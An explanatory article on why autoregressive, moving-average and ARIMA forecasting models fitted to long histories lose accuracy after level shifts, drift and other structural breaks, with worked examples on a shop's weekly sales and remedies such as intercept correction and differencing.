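# Why forecasting models fitted to long histories lose accuracy when the process changes quickly

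## What autoregressive and moving-average models assume about the past

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity, such as a product's weekly sales, from its own past values. Two of its oldest tools are the autoregressive (AR) model, which predicts the next value from a weighted sum of past values, and the moving-average (MA) model, which predicts it from a weighted sum of past random shocks. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins combined the two into a general method in a 1970 textbook, and forecasters still call this family Box–Jenkins models.

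The weights in these models are fixed numbers. A forecaster estimates them from history and applies them to a later period, which makes sense only if the process that produced the old data also produces the new. But businesses change their products, suppliers and customers, so old observations may describe a process that no longer exists. Discarding those observations, however, can leave too few recent ones to estimate the weights reliably.

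### An autoregressive forecast by hand

The simplest autoregressive model, AR(1), looks back one period:

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the value in period t, c is a constant, φ (phi) is the weight on the previous value, and εₜ is the shock, the part of yₜ that cannot be predicted from the past. The shocks are white noise, meaning that they average zero, have a constant variance and are uncorrelated with one another. An AR(p) model adds terms for earlier values, back to p periods ago.

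Suppose a forecaster has fitted the model to a shop's weekly sales and found c = 20 and φ = 0.8. This week the shop sold 120 units, so the forecast for next week is 20 + 0.8 × 120 = 116. Next week's shock is unknown but averages zero, so the forecast omits it. The forecast for the week after uses 116 in place of the missing observation, which gives 20 + 0.8 × 116 = 112.8. The next forecast is 110.2, and later ones continue to fall towards 100, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each week.

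The figure of 100 is the long-run mean of the process, c/(1 − φ) = 20/0.2, estimated entirely from the history. If the shop has since won a large customer and now sells about 120 units in an ordinary week, the forecasts will still move back toward 100 and will repeatedly be too low.

### Two things called a moving average

The MA(1) model replaces the previous value with the previous shock:

yₜ = c + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

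In this model, c is the mean. Suppose c = 100, θ (theta) = 0.5, and last week's forecast was 100 but sales were 120. The shock was 20, and half of it carries over, so the forecast for the following week is 110. The forecast for the week after that returns to 100, because a shock in an MA(1) model lasts only one extra period, whereas in an AR(1) model it fades gradually. The forecaster can't observe the shocks directly and has to reconstruct them from the model's past errors, each of which depends on the one before. The demand-forecasting chapter *ARIMA models* explains that this makes MA models harder to estimate than AR models, which need only an ordinary regression.

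A simple moving average, unlike an MA model, is the plain average of the last n observations. If the last four weeks brought sales of 96, 104, 100 and 120, the four-week average is 105, and 105 is the forecast for every future week. It uses past values instead of past shocks, and it has no coefficients to estimate. "Moving-average methods" can mean either, and the difference matters when the process changes. Four weeks after a jump in sales, a four-week simple moving average uses only sales from after the jump, while an MA model keeps its old constant c until someone estimates it again.

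### Stationarity, and what differencing can do about its absence

In a stationary process, the mean, variance and correlations over time stay constant. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of a widely used online textbook, defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. An AR(1) process is stationary only if φ lies between −1 and 1, because otherwise deviations from the mean do not shrink over time. Series with trends or regular seasons are not stationary, but series with irregular cycles can be. The textbook counts the yearly number of Canadian lynx furs traded as stationary, although the lynx population boomed and crashed, because the crashes came at irregular intervals.

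Few business series are stationary as they stand. Most statistical forecasting methods, according to Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing*, assume only that some transformation can make a series approximately so. The usual transformation is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the period before, Δyₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁. An AR and MA model applied to the differenced series is an ARIMA model, where the I stands for "integrated". With one term of each kind and one round of differencing, ARIMA(1,1,1) reads:

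Δyₜ = c + φΔyₜ₋₁ + θεₜ₋₁ + εₜ

In the general notation ARIMA(p,d,q), p counts the AR terms, d the rounds of differencing and q the MA terms. To get back to sales, the forecaster adds the predicted change to the last observed value. (One member of the family, ARIMA(0,1,1), gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing.)

Differencing, which subtracts the previous value from each observation, removes stochastic trends. The simplest case is the random walk, yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, in which every shock permanently changes the level and the series has no mean to return to. Differencing it leaves only white noise. Differencing also removes a straight-line trend, so sales that grow by two units a week become changes that average two. The best forecast of a random walk is its last value, called the naive forecast, so the old mean that misled the AR(1) model no longer affects the forecast.

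According to the edition of the Box–Jenkins textbook hosted by O'Reilly, the series that suit this treatment are homogeneous, meaning that one part behaves much like any other apart from its local level, or its level and trend. Several common changes violate this condition.

A change in a model's coefficients remains in the series after differencing. Suppose the coefficient φ of an AR(1) process falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because occasional customers have replaced regular ones. The correlation between one change and the next is −(1 − φ)/2, so it moves from −0.1 to −0.4, and a single coefficient fitted to the whole differenced series describes neither period. A change in variance also remains. If the shocks become three times as large, so do the random swings in the differences. Taking logarithms helps when the swings grow in proportion to the level, but not when they grow while the level stays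 the same.

Forecasters usually handle seasonal patterns with seasonal differences, subtracting from each month the same month of the previous year. This works when the pattern repeats. If a retailer moves its main promotion from December to November, a forecast that repeats last year's value misses the promotion in November and expects it again in December. The model carries the new pattern forward only after a full year. Extra differencing is not a safe precaution because, as OTexts warns, it creates correlations that were not in the data. For example, differencing a white noise series (φ = 0 in the formula above) gives neighbouring changes a correlation of −0.5.

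### Why these models need long histories

Estimates from few observations are imprecise, and adding data improves them slowly. As a general rule, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the data halves the error (Reed, Matthews and colleagues, 2026, *Time Series Analysis for Physiological and Endocrinological Data*).

In an AR(1) model of the shop's weekly sales, the standard error of φ is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), which at φ = 0.8 gives 0.12 from 25 weeks of data and 0.06 from 100. The long-run mean is much harder to estimate because each week's sales depend on the previous week's. When φ is 0.8, a hundred weeks hold about as much information on the mean as eleven independent observations. The mean's standard error is roughly σ/((1 − φ)√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. With σ = 10, that is 10 units after 25 weeks, 5 after 100 and 2.5 after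 400. Four hundred weeks is nearly eight years, and few products keep the same packaging, price and competitors for that long.

Seasonal models need even more data. According to R-bloggers' *Fitting models to short time series*, seasonality usually adds m − 1 parameters for a season of m periods, or eleven for monthly data. Five years of monthly sales contain 60 observations but only five Decembers, and seasonal differencing uses up the whole first year. *Optimal Combination Forecasts on Retail Multi-Dimensional Sales Data* (2019) calculates that a seasonal ARIMA model of weekly sales with one AR term, one ordinary difference and one seasonal difference reaches back 1 + 1 + 52 = 54 weeks, and that fitting it properly takes at least another full season of 52 weeks. The paper's retail series covered 110 weeks, so setting aside four for a test left exactly the minimum of 106.

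Published advice on minimum sample sizes is more definite than the evidence for it justifies. *ARIMA Procedure*, a manual page for the statistics package SAS, calls for at least 30 observations, and Columbia Public Health's *Box-Jenkins Methodology* recommends 50 to 100. *Protocol for a quasi-experimental analysis*, a plan for a study of English supermarket sales, describes 50 as an accepted rule of thumb. Reed and colleagues consider that rule an oversimplification in many cases because it ignores how variable the data are. OTexts' *Some practical forecasting issues* finds "no justification whatever" for the minimum of 30.

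Counting a model's unknowns gives a justifiable minimum sample size, because a model needs more observations than parameters. An AR(1) model has three parameters (its constant, its coefficient and the variance of its shocks), so it needs at least four observations. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, apply this kind of reasoning to seasonal models. The textbook chapter *Know your time series* quotes their minimums of nine quarters or 17 months for seasonal exponential smoothing, a method that weights recent observations more heavily. The monthly figure is one more than the number of unknowns, which are three smoothing weights, a starting level, a starting trend and eleven seasonal terms. Hyndman and Kostenko warn that reaching the minimum does not ensure adequate estimates. The number of extra observations needed depends on how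 noisy the data are, and they offer no simple rule for calculating it.

A short history can support forecasts, but only from simple models. OTexts describes an automatic procedure that chose an ARIMA model, with a penalty for each added parameter, for each of the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in the M-competition, an early contest between forecasting methods. The procedure chose models with no coefficients for 54 series and one coefficient for 73, and only two series got as many as three.

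### Kinds of change

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates the data, occurring at a particular date. Drift is gradual, continuing change with no single date. The table groups the changes a business forecaster is likely to meet according to the part of the process they affect.

| Kind of change | What changes | Business example |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | The mean, at one date | New packaging lifts a product's weekly sales from 100 to 120 |
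| Drift | The mean or the coefficients, a little each period | Customers move gradually from a chain's shops to its website |
| Changed seasonality | The pattern within the year | A retailer moves its main promotion from December to November |
| Changed response to price | The coefficient on price, in a model that includes price | A cheaper rival arrives, and a discount that used to add 40 sales adds 15 |
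| Changed variance | The size of the shocks | A wholesaler swaps many small buyers for a few large ones, with the same average demand |

One part of the process can change while the rest stays the same. *Know your time series* gives the example of new packaging, which may shift the level but leave the trend and seasonal pattern unchanged, so the old history is still good for estimating those two. An AR or MA model without a price term cannot represent the fourth kind of change, an altered response to discounts, which therefore appears as unexplained shocks.

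Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, distinguish three kinds of change: a step (also called a level shift), a pulse, which returns to the baseline, and a ramp, which changes the slope. In earlier work, they found that bad publicity about cholesterol drugs called statins produced a pulse in the number of patients stopping treatment and a lasting step down in the number of prescriptions dispensed. In the first month after such an event, a pulse and a step can look identical. The date of a change can also be unclear. When Australia announced tighter rules on the sedative alprazolam, prescribing began to fall before the rules took effect.

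### Measuring the damage

Research on this problem often uses four measures of forecast error. Suppose the shop's last four weeks of sales were 100, 112, 104 and 114. The forecast for each of the next two weeks is 110, and actual sales are 100 and 130. The error is actual sales minus the forecast, so the two errors are −10 and +20.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared forecast error (MSFE) | Average of the squared errors | (100 + 400)/2 = 250 |
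| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average size of the errors, ignoring sign | (10 + 20)/2 = 15 |
| Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) | Average of each absolute error divided by the mean of forecast and outcome | (10/105 + 20/120)/2 = 13.1% |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | MAE divided by the MAE of one-step naive forecasts on the past data | 15/10 = 1.5 |

The MSFE is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. Here the average error is +5 and each error lies 15 away from that average, so the MSFE is 5² + 15² = 250. Squaring also gives large misses a heavy weight. In an example from the chapter *Error measures*, ten forecasts each miss by one unit. If one outcome changes so that its forecast misses by nine, the MAE rises from 1 to 1.8 and the MSFE from 1 to 9. A method that does well in calm periods and fails badly at a break will therefore look worse on the MSFE than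 on the MAE.

The sMAPE allows comparison between products of different size, but despite its name it isn't symmetric. With demand of 10, a forecast of 9 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 11 scores 9.5%. When demand is zero, every positive forecast scores 200%, regardless of its size. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the MASE to avoid such problems. A MASE above 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts are poor, since they may reach many periods ahead while the naive forecasts in the denominator reach only one. *Error measures* cites competitive methods that scored 1.38 on monthly series and 2.28 on yearly ones. The MASE is also harder to interpret after the process changes, because its denominator comes from the old data. If a product's weekly swings have doubled since a change of supplier, even the best possible forecast will have a high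 MASE, because its errors are divided by those of naive forecasts from the calmer years.

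## How a change in the process turns into forecast errors

After the process changes, forecasts from a model fitted to the old data can keep missing in the same direction, which is bias, or scatter more widely around the right value, which is variance. A shop whose forecasts are too low every week keeps running out of stock, whereas errors that alternate between too high and too low partly cancel over a month.

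### An autoregressive model after a level shift

The bias of an AR(1) model is easiest to derive from its long-run mean, μ = c/(1 − φ). If the latest observation is yₜ, the forecast for h weeks ahead is:

forecast = μ + φʰ(yₜ − μ)

Now suppose the mean of the process moves from μ to μ*, while φ stays the same. The best available forecast becomes μ* + φʰ(yₜ − μ*), but the forecaster is still using μ. Subtracting one expression from the other gives the average error:

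bias = (1 − φʰ)(μ* − μ)

The latest observation cancels out, so the bias is the same after a good week as after a bad one.

For example, suppose a shop's weekly sales average 100 units, with φ = 0.5 and therefore a constant c of 50. A new customer raises the average to 130. After a typical week at the new level, the model forecasts 50 + 0.5 × 130 = 115 for the next week, which is 15 too low. Forecasts for later weeks are closer to the old mean, so the error grows towards 30. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 10, bias soon accounts for most of the mean squared forecast error (MSFE).

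| Weeks ahead | Average error | Error variance | MSFE | Share of MSFE due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 100 | 325 | 69% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 125 | 631 | 80% |
| 4 | 28.1 | 133 | 924 | 86% |

These errors don't fade as new data arrive. Next week the shop again sells about 130 units, and the model again forecasts 115. Each new observation enters the forecast through φ, but the constant stays the same. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, prove that forecasts from regression models in general stay biased in the same way until the forecaster changes the estimate of the mean. Their proof holds even if the forecaster knew the old process exactly, so fitting the old data better doesn't prevent the bias.

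The one-week error also shrinks as φ grows, because a larger φ gives the latest observation more weight in the forecast. The error would be the full 30 with φ at zero and only 6 with φ at 0.8.

The forecast error in the first week depends on whether sales jump or build up gradually. If the customer's whole order of 30 units comes at once, the forecast made the week before misses by 30, and later one-week forecasts miss by 15. If the constant rises from 50 to 65 and sales climb to 115, then 122.5 and so on, the one-week error is 15 from the start. Castle and colleagues expect gradual responses to be more common in economic data, so a level shift often won't look like a single step on a chart.

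### The lag of a simple moving average

A simple moving average has no constant that can go out of date, so it recovers from a level shift by itself. An average over n weeks takes n weeks to recover. When k of those weeks come after the shift, the other n − k still reflect the old mean, and the bias is (n − k)/n times the shift. The table shows the shop's one-week forecasts after sales jump from 100 to 130 all at once.

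| Week after the jump | AR(1), never refitted | 4-week average | 12-week average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| 7 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 13 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The AR(1) model is more accurate at first because its forecast reflects half of the jump within a week. The four-week average becomes more accurate than the AR(1) model after week 3, and the 12-week average does so after week 7.

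Steady drift, by contrast, causes an error that lasts as long as the drift does. The observations in an n-week average are between one and n weeks older than the week being forecast, or (n + 1)/2 weeks on average. If sales rise by b units a week, the forecast is therefore too low by b(n + 1)/2. With growth of two units a week, a four-week average lags by 5 units and a 12-week average by 13. A shorter average lags less but passes on more of the random variation.

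The AR(1) model with a fixed mean does much worse under drift, because actual sales keep moving further from the old mean. If average sales start at 100 and rise by two units a week, the model's one-week forecast is 11 units too low in the tenth week and 51 too low in the fiftieth.

### Which changes do the most damage

The economists David Hendry and Michael Clements have spent decades studying why economic forecasts fail. They say a forecast fails when it is significantly less accurate than the model's past fit would lead one to expect, so a volatile series can produce large errors without forecast failure. Their *Economic Forecasting* (2001) lists nine possible sources of forecast error. They separate deterministic terms, such as constants and linear trends, from stochastic terms, which are variables with unknown future values, such as sales or prices.

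| Source of error | Example for the shop | Effect, according to Hendry and Clements |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a constant or trend | A new customer lifts average sales | The main cause of systematic failure |
| Change in the coefficient of a stochastic term | Good weeks carry over less into the next | Small, if the means stay the same |
| Wrong constant or trend in the model | The model leaves out steady growth | Serious, because it acts like a level shift |
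| Wrong stochastic terms in the model | The model leaves out the weather | Less damaging |
| Poor estimate of a constant or trend | Only 25 weeks of data to estimate the mean | Serious, because it acts like a level shift |
| Poor estimate of another coefficient | Only 25 weeks of data to estimate φ | Less damaging |
| Errors in the data | Last week's returns are not yet in the records | Serious when the latest figure is wrong |
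| Change in the variance of the shocks | Orders become larger and rarer | Less accuracy, but rarely systematic failure |
| Shocks that add up over the forecast period | The shop forecasts ten weeks ahead | Less accuracy, but rarely systematic failure |

Leaving out a relevant variable ranks low because it doesn't by itself make forecasts less accurate than the forecaster had reason to expect. Suppose the weather affects the shop's sales and the model ignores it. The estimated constant already includes the weather's average effect, and the past errors already include its variation. As long as the weather behaves as before, future errors will be about as large as past ones, although including the weather in the model could make them smaller.

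Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, illustrate the ranking with a simulated system of two variables, each of which depends on the past values of both. In one version, they changed all the constants and feedback coefficients partway through by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the shocks, but chose the changes so that the long-run means stayed the same. On a chart, the result looks almost the same as the series with no change. In another version, they changed only the long-run means, by three standard deviations, and the break is obvious on the chart.

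Clements and Hendry's real example is a model of the British money supply measure M1, which is mostly cash and current accounts. The equation for M1 had held steady for almost a decade. In 1984 banks began to pay interest on current accounts, which gave people a reason to hold more money in them. Clements and Hendry estimated the model on data up to mid-1985 and forecast the next four years, one quarter ahead at a time. The model repeatedly forecast falls in inflation-adjusted M1 during its fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes lay outside the 95% prediction intervals.

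Clements and Hendry's forecasts of M1 growth were more accurate at most horizons of several quarters than at one quarter, the reverse of the usual pattern. The AR(1) example shows why this can happen when forecasting growth rather than the level. The bias in the forecast level of the shop's sales increases with the horizon, from 15 to 22.5 to 26.25. The bias in the forecast change from one week to the next is the difference between successive values, so it shrinks from 15 to 7.5 to 3.75. Most of the predicted fall back toward 100 comes in the first weeks.

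Level shifts and changed coefficients are harder to separate in practice than in the taxonomy. For example, the discount has added only 15 sales, instead of 40, since a cheaper rival arrived. If the shop runs the discount one week in four and its other weeks are unaffected, average weekly sales fall by 6.25, so the changed coefficient also produces a level shift. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that parameters are unlikely to change separately. The theory establishes that the part of a change that moves the mean does most of the harm to forecasts.

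The ranking also applies only to forecasting. Hendry and Clements point out that the breaks that matter least for forecasts can matter most for policy advice, because they are hard to detect and change the effect of an action. For example, a retailer who assumes that customers still respond to discounts as they used to may forecast average sales fairly well but choose the wrong discount.

### Changes that leave the mean alone

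Pesaran and Timmermann's *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* (a 2003 working paper, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2005) gives an exact result for an AR model whose coefficients or shock variance change at some date. If the forecaster fits one model to data from both sides of the break, the one-step forecast errors still average zero, provided that the mean of the process has not changed and that positive and negative shocks of the same size are equally likely.

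The proof relies on symmetry, which a shift in the mean destroys. If every shock had the opposite sign, the series would be reflected around its mean. The estimated coefficients would stay the same, because they depend on products of deviations from the mean, and reversing both signs leaves each product unchanged. The forecast error would have the opposite sign. Since the two histories are equally likely, every positive error has a matching negative one, and the average error is zero.

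The mean depends on both c and φ, so a change in φ alone moves it. If c is 20 and φ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the mean falls from 100 to 40. To keep the mean at 100, as the result requires, c would have to rise to 50 at the same time.

A change in φ makes forecasts less accurate even when the mean stays the same. Suppose φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the mean remains 100, and the shop keeps using 0.5. After a week with sales of 120, the shop forecasts 110, when 116 would be best. After a week with sales of 80, it forecasts 90, when 84 would be best. These errors of +6 and −6 average out to zero over time, but each one still leaves the shop with too little or too much stock. Such errors raise the MSFE by a quarter, from 100 to 125 if the shocks have a standard deviation of 10. The level shift from 100 to 130 raised it to 325.

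Refitting the model further reduces the extra forecast error caused by a break. In one of Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, φ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the forecaster fits the model to 100 observations from before the break and 100 from after it. The typical error, measured by the square root of the MSFE, is then about 1.02 times the standard deviation of the shocks, compared with 1.006 times without a break.

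Pesaran and Timmermann also simulated breaks in the mean, and these turned out to be surprisingly cheap. The lowest errors generally came from using a lot of data from before the break. The formula for the AR(1) bias accounts for much of this. Their mean moved by only one standard deviation of the shocks and φ was 0.9, so even a model that kept the old mean would have had a one-step bias of 0.1 standard deviations. A level shift causes serious forecast failure when it is large relative to the noise and the series is not too persistent, or when the forecasts reach many periods ahead. (How much old data to keep is a separate problem, which depends on the size and date of the break.)

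### Why an ignored break looks like persistence

So far the AR(1) model has kept its old coefficients. Refitting it to the whole history without allowing for the break also causes a problem, because the estimate of φ comes out high. After a level shift from 100 to 130, the overall average is between the two levels. Nearly all the early observations are below it and nearly all the later ones are above it, so each observation tends to be on the same side of the average as its neighbour. The model can represent this only with a high value of φ.

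The size of the effect is easy to approximate. Let s² be the variance of sales around their current mean, and let p be the share of observations that come after a shift of size d. The shift adds V = p(1 − p)d² to the overall variance, and it adds almost the same amount to the covariance between neighbouring weeks. In a long sample the estimated coefficient is therefore close to:

(φs² + V)/(s² + V)

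For the shop, s² is 133. If half the history comes after the shift, V is 225 and the estimate of φ is 0.81, although the true value was 0.5 throughout.

This makes the refitted model overreact to random events. If a spell of good weather adds 20 sales in one week, the forecast for four weeks later should rise by about one sale, but with a coefficient of 0.81 it rises by nearly nine.

But the mistaken coefficient also reduces the forecast bias. The refitted model has a mean of 115 and puts heavy weight on the latest observation, so its one-week forecasts are only about 3 units too low, compared with 15 for the model that was never refitted. Its MSFE is 121, not far above the minimum of 100. The improvement is smaller soon after the shift. With 100 weeks of data from before the shift and only ten from after it, the same approximation gives a coefficient of 0.68 and a bias of about 9 units.

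A break can even make a stationary series look like a random walk, for which φ equals 1 (a unit root). In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) found that standard tests cannot reject a unit root, however much data there is, when a series is stationary around a trend line whose level or slope changes once. The reason is clearest when the slope changes, because a single straight line then fits worse and worse as the sample grows, so V keeps increasing and the estimate of φ approaches 1.

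Perron then built tests that allow for a break. He applied them to the Nelson–Plosser data, a set of long American economic series, allowing for a change in level at the 1929 crash, and to American output after the Second World War, allowing for a change in slope after 1973. The new tests rejected the unit root for most of the series. He interpreted this to mean that only the crash and the 1973 oil price shock had permanent effects.

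That conclusion depends on how one chooses the break date. Perron took 1929 and 1973 as given, but anyone who picks a date after looking at the data is likely to find one where a break seems to fit. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* instead searches over possible dates and adjusts the tests for the search. For postwar output in seven rich countries, these tests could not reject the unit root in five, including the United States, but they favoured a shifted trend for Japan. Failing to reject a unit root doesn't prove there is one, so the two explanations can remain hard to tell apart even with decades of data.

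### What happens to prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, often 95%. Forecasters usually calculate it by adding a margin on each side of the forecast, based on the size of the model's past errors. The margin allows for future shocks and sometimes for imprecise estimates, but not for a change in the process.

The shop's one-week interval is the forecast plus or minus 19.6 units. After the level shift, the interval is still that wide, but its centre is 15 units too low. If the shocks are normally distributed, it now contains the outcome 68% of the time instead of 95%. The four-week interval, whose centre is 28 units too low, contains the outcome only 32% of the time. In nearly all the misses, the outcome is above the interval, so a shop that holds enough stock to meet the upper limit will run out far more often than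 it planned.

If instead the standard deviation of the shocks doubles to 20 and the mean stays at 100, the one-week interval contains 67% of outcomes, about as few as after the level shift, but the misses are evenly divided between high and low. The point forecasts are as good as they can be, so the forecaster only needs to widen the interval.

Refitting across an ignored level shift can instead make forecast intervals too wide, because the shift of 30 units raises the estimated variance as if it were ordinary noise. When half of the history comes from after the shift, the 95% interval for the distant future extends about 37 units on each side, although 23 would be enough. The shop would then hold more safety stock than it needs.

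Clements and Hendry explain why assuming a distribution with fatter tails, in which extreme shocks are more common, doesn't capture a level shift. With fat tails, an extreme week is little help in predicting whether the next shock will be positive or negative, whereas after a level shift the following weeks stay near the new mean. Wider forecast intervals make the first observation after the shift less surprising, but they remain centred on the wrong value.

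### One break, three forecasting methods

These effects can rarely be tested cleanly on real series, because nobody knows what would have happened without the break, but simulated series can be generated both with and without it. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) generated sets of 300 monthly series, each with 144 observations, from seasonal ARIMA models. They then produced the same series again with a single level shift of three times the series' median standard deviation, so the two versions are identical until the shift.

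They compared three methods, each of which forecast the last 18 months:

- The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same month of the previous year.
- AutoETS fits an exponential smoothing model, chosen automatically, to the whole history.
- NHITS, a neural network, bases its forecast on only the latest 18 months.

The table shows how much the shift increased the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), averaged over five sets of series. The first row shows the error without any shift.

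| Position of the shift | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift (MASE) | 1.012 | 0.807 | 0.716 |
| 72 months before the forecast origin | +0.000 | +0.070 | +0.005 |
| 36 months before | +0.000 | +0.070 | +0.014 |
| 18 months before | +0.000 | +0.078 | +0.334 |
| 6 months before | +1.140 | +0.150 | +1.393 |
| 1 month before | +1.620 | +1.441 | +1.903 |
| 6 months after | +1.140 | +1.280 | +1.333 |

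Counting the forecast months at the wrong level explains the seasonal naive results almost exactly. The method copies the last 12 months, then repeats the first six of them to complete the 18-month forecast. If the shift came six months before the forecast origin, the first six copied months are from before the shift. They appear twice, so 12 of the 18 values are at the wrong level. If the shift came one month before, 17 are. The ratio of 12 to 17 is about 0.7, as is the ratio of the corresponding increases in error, 1.140 and 1.620. Once a full year has passed since the shift, the forecasts no longer include the old level.

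Of the three methods, only AutoETS coped well with a shift six months old. Its error rose by about a fifth, while the seasonal naive method's error more than doubled and NHITS's almost tripled. Exponential smoothing gives more weight to recent observations, and six of them were enough to bring its estimated level most of the way to the new one. But shifts as much as six years old also raised AutoETS's error slightly, while they had almost no effect on the other two methods. This is probably because of the false persistence described above: a jump anywhere in the history favours a model that reacts strongly to new observations, including the noise in them.

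NHITS was the most accurate method without a shift, but a shift one or six months old raised its error more than it raised the error of either other method. A shift 18 months old falls at the edge of NHITS's input. It raised the error by 0.334, but the results varied widely between the five sets, with a standard error of 0.229.

NHITS still had the lowest total error when the shift was three or six years old, but AutoETS had the lowest by a wide margin when it was six months old. The experiment was limited to one size of shift and a small neural network with little tuning, and Sprangers and colleagues work for Nixtla, the company that develops the software. It also didn't include an AR model with fixed coefficients, whose bias would have lasted however long before the forecast origin the shift occurred.

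### Breaks after the forecast origin

In the last row of the SynForecast table, the shift comes six months into the forecast period. All three methods had similarly large errors because the data they used contained no sign of the shift. Hendry and Clements state as a general rule that no method can be robust to a break that happens after the forecast is made. They compared models with a fixed long-run mean to models of changes, which adapt much faster, and found that such a break reduces the accuracy of both equally on average, so faster adaptation helps only with the next forecast.

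Even then, a forecaster may not be able to detect the change at once. After the shop's shift to 130, the one-week errors average 15 with a standard deviation of 10, so after two weeks their average is about two standard errors from zero. If sales had risen by only 10 units, the average error would be 5, and it would take 16 weeks to reach two standard errors. By that time the shop might have changed its prices or gained another customer. A forecaster can add recent errors back to the forecast, a method known as intercept correction, but only after those errors have occurred.

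Forecasters can learn about a change from outside the series before it appears in the data. A shop's sales history cannot contain a contract signed yesterday, but the owner knows about it and can raise next month's forecast. Forecasters using the British money model could have done the same. The new interest payments on current accounts were public knowledge before the first forecast, and Clements and Hendry conclude that whether the model breaks down depends on whether the forecaster adjusts its interest rate variable to include them.

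## Correcting or differencing a model after a level shift

If a shop's average weekly sales rise from 100 to 130 and its AR(1) forecasts become 15 units too low, the shop can correct them without refitting the model by using the last few observations in place of the old mean. However, more of the random variation in those observations then passes into the forecast.

### When the naive forecast wins

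The error of a naive forecast is the change from one week to the next. In an AR(1) process, that change has a variance of 2σ²/(1 + φ), which is 133 when φ is 0.5 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 10. Once sales have settled at their new level, the forecast and the outcome both average 130, so the MSFE is still 133. The fitted model has an MSFE of 100 if nothing changes, but 325 after the shift.

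The size of shift at which the naive forecast becomes the better choice follows from writing both methods as one formula. A forecaster who uses m as the mean forecasts m + φ(yₜ − m). If the true mean is now μ*, the error is:

error = (1 − φ)(μ* − m) + εₜ₊₁

The MSFE is therefore σ² plus (1 − φ)² times the average squared gap between m and μ*. The old model sets m to the old mean, so the gap is the size of the shift. The naive forecast sets m to yₜ, so the gap is this week's deviation from the new mean, and its average square is the variance of the series. The naive forecast has the lower MSFE when the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the series, whatever the value of φ.

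For the shop, that standard deviation is √133, or 11.5 units. The threshold is the same for forecasts h weeks ahead, because the factor (1 − φ)² becomes (1 − φʰ)² for both methods.

In their 2016 overview, Castle and colleagues compare methods of this kind to insurance. The naive forecast adds 33 to the shop's MSFE in normal times and lowers it by 192 after a shift of 30. It reduces the shop's overall MSFE if more than about one in seven forecasts are made after a shift of that size that the model doesn't yet include.

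### Adding back recent errors

An intercept correction adds the mean of the model's last k errors to its forecast. After the shift, this raises the shop's one-week forecast by 15 on average, which removes the bias. What remains is next week's shock minus the average of the last k shocks:

MSFE = σ²(1 + 1/k)

A correction based on one error gives an MSFE of 200, compared with 125 for four errors and 110 for ten. The figures are the same when there has been no shift, since the correction then adds only noise. Matching the naive forecast takes three errors, or nine when φ is 0.8, because the naive forecast is harder to beat in a more persistent series.

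The formula holds only if the shift is at least k periods old. Suppose the shop averages its last ten errors, but the constant in its sales process rose only four weeks ago. Six of the ten errors come from before the change, so the correction is 6 units instead of 15. The remaining bias of 9 raises the MSFE to 191, and averaging only the last four errors would make it much lower. If sales jumped by the full 30 at once, the first error was 30, and the correction is too large until that week drops out of the average.

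For forecasts several weeks ahead, the forecaster also has to decide how far to carry the correction. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, compared several schemes, such as adding the latest error at every step, adding it at the first step only, and letting it fade. If only the constant has changed, adding the latest error at every step removes the bias at every horizon. The shop's uncorrected four-week forecast is about 28 units too low. Adding 15 at each of the four steps, with half of each addition carrying over to the next week, raises that forecast by 15 + 7.5 + 3.75 + 1.9, or about 28. Adding 15 at the first step only raises the four-week forecast by less than 2.

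But carrying one week's error forward also carries forward that week's random shock. The four-week MSFE is 484 with this correction, compared with 924 for the uncorrected model and 250 for the naive forecast. Averaging four errors lowers the MSFE to 221.

### Differencing the fitted model

Another way to remove the old mean is to difference the model after fitting it. Subtracting the AR(1) equation for this week from the equation for next week cancels the constant and leaves:

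forecast = yₜ + φ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

Differencing the model gives the same forecast as adding its latest error as an intercept correction. The original forecast is c + φyₜ, and the latest error is yₜ − c − φyₜ₋₁. Their sum is yₜ + φ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁), which is the differenced model's forecast. The MSFE is therefore 200 for both methods.

With an ARIMA model, the forecaster differences the data before fitting the model. For the shop, an AR model fitted to the weekly changes has a coefficient of about −0.25, so its forecast is three-quarters of this week's sales plus a quarter of last week's. Its MSFE is 125, both without a shift and after a shift has settled. For a plain AR(1) process, then, differencing after fitting protects against shifts but sacrifices a lot of accuracy.

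Differencing is more useful when the model contains other variables. Suppose the shop's model includes a discount that adds 40 sales. The differenced model still adds 40 to the forecast for the week when a discount begins, while the naive forecast ignores the discount.

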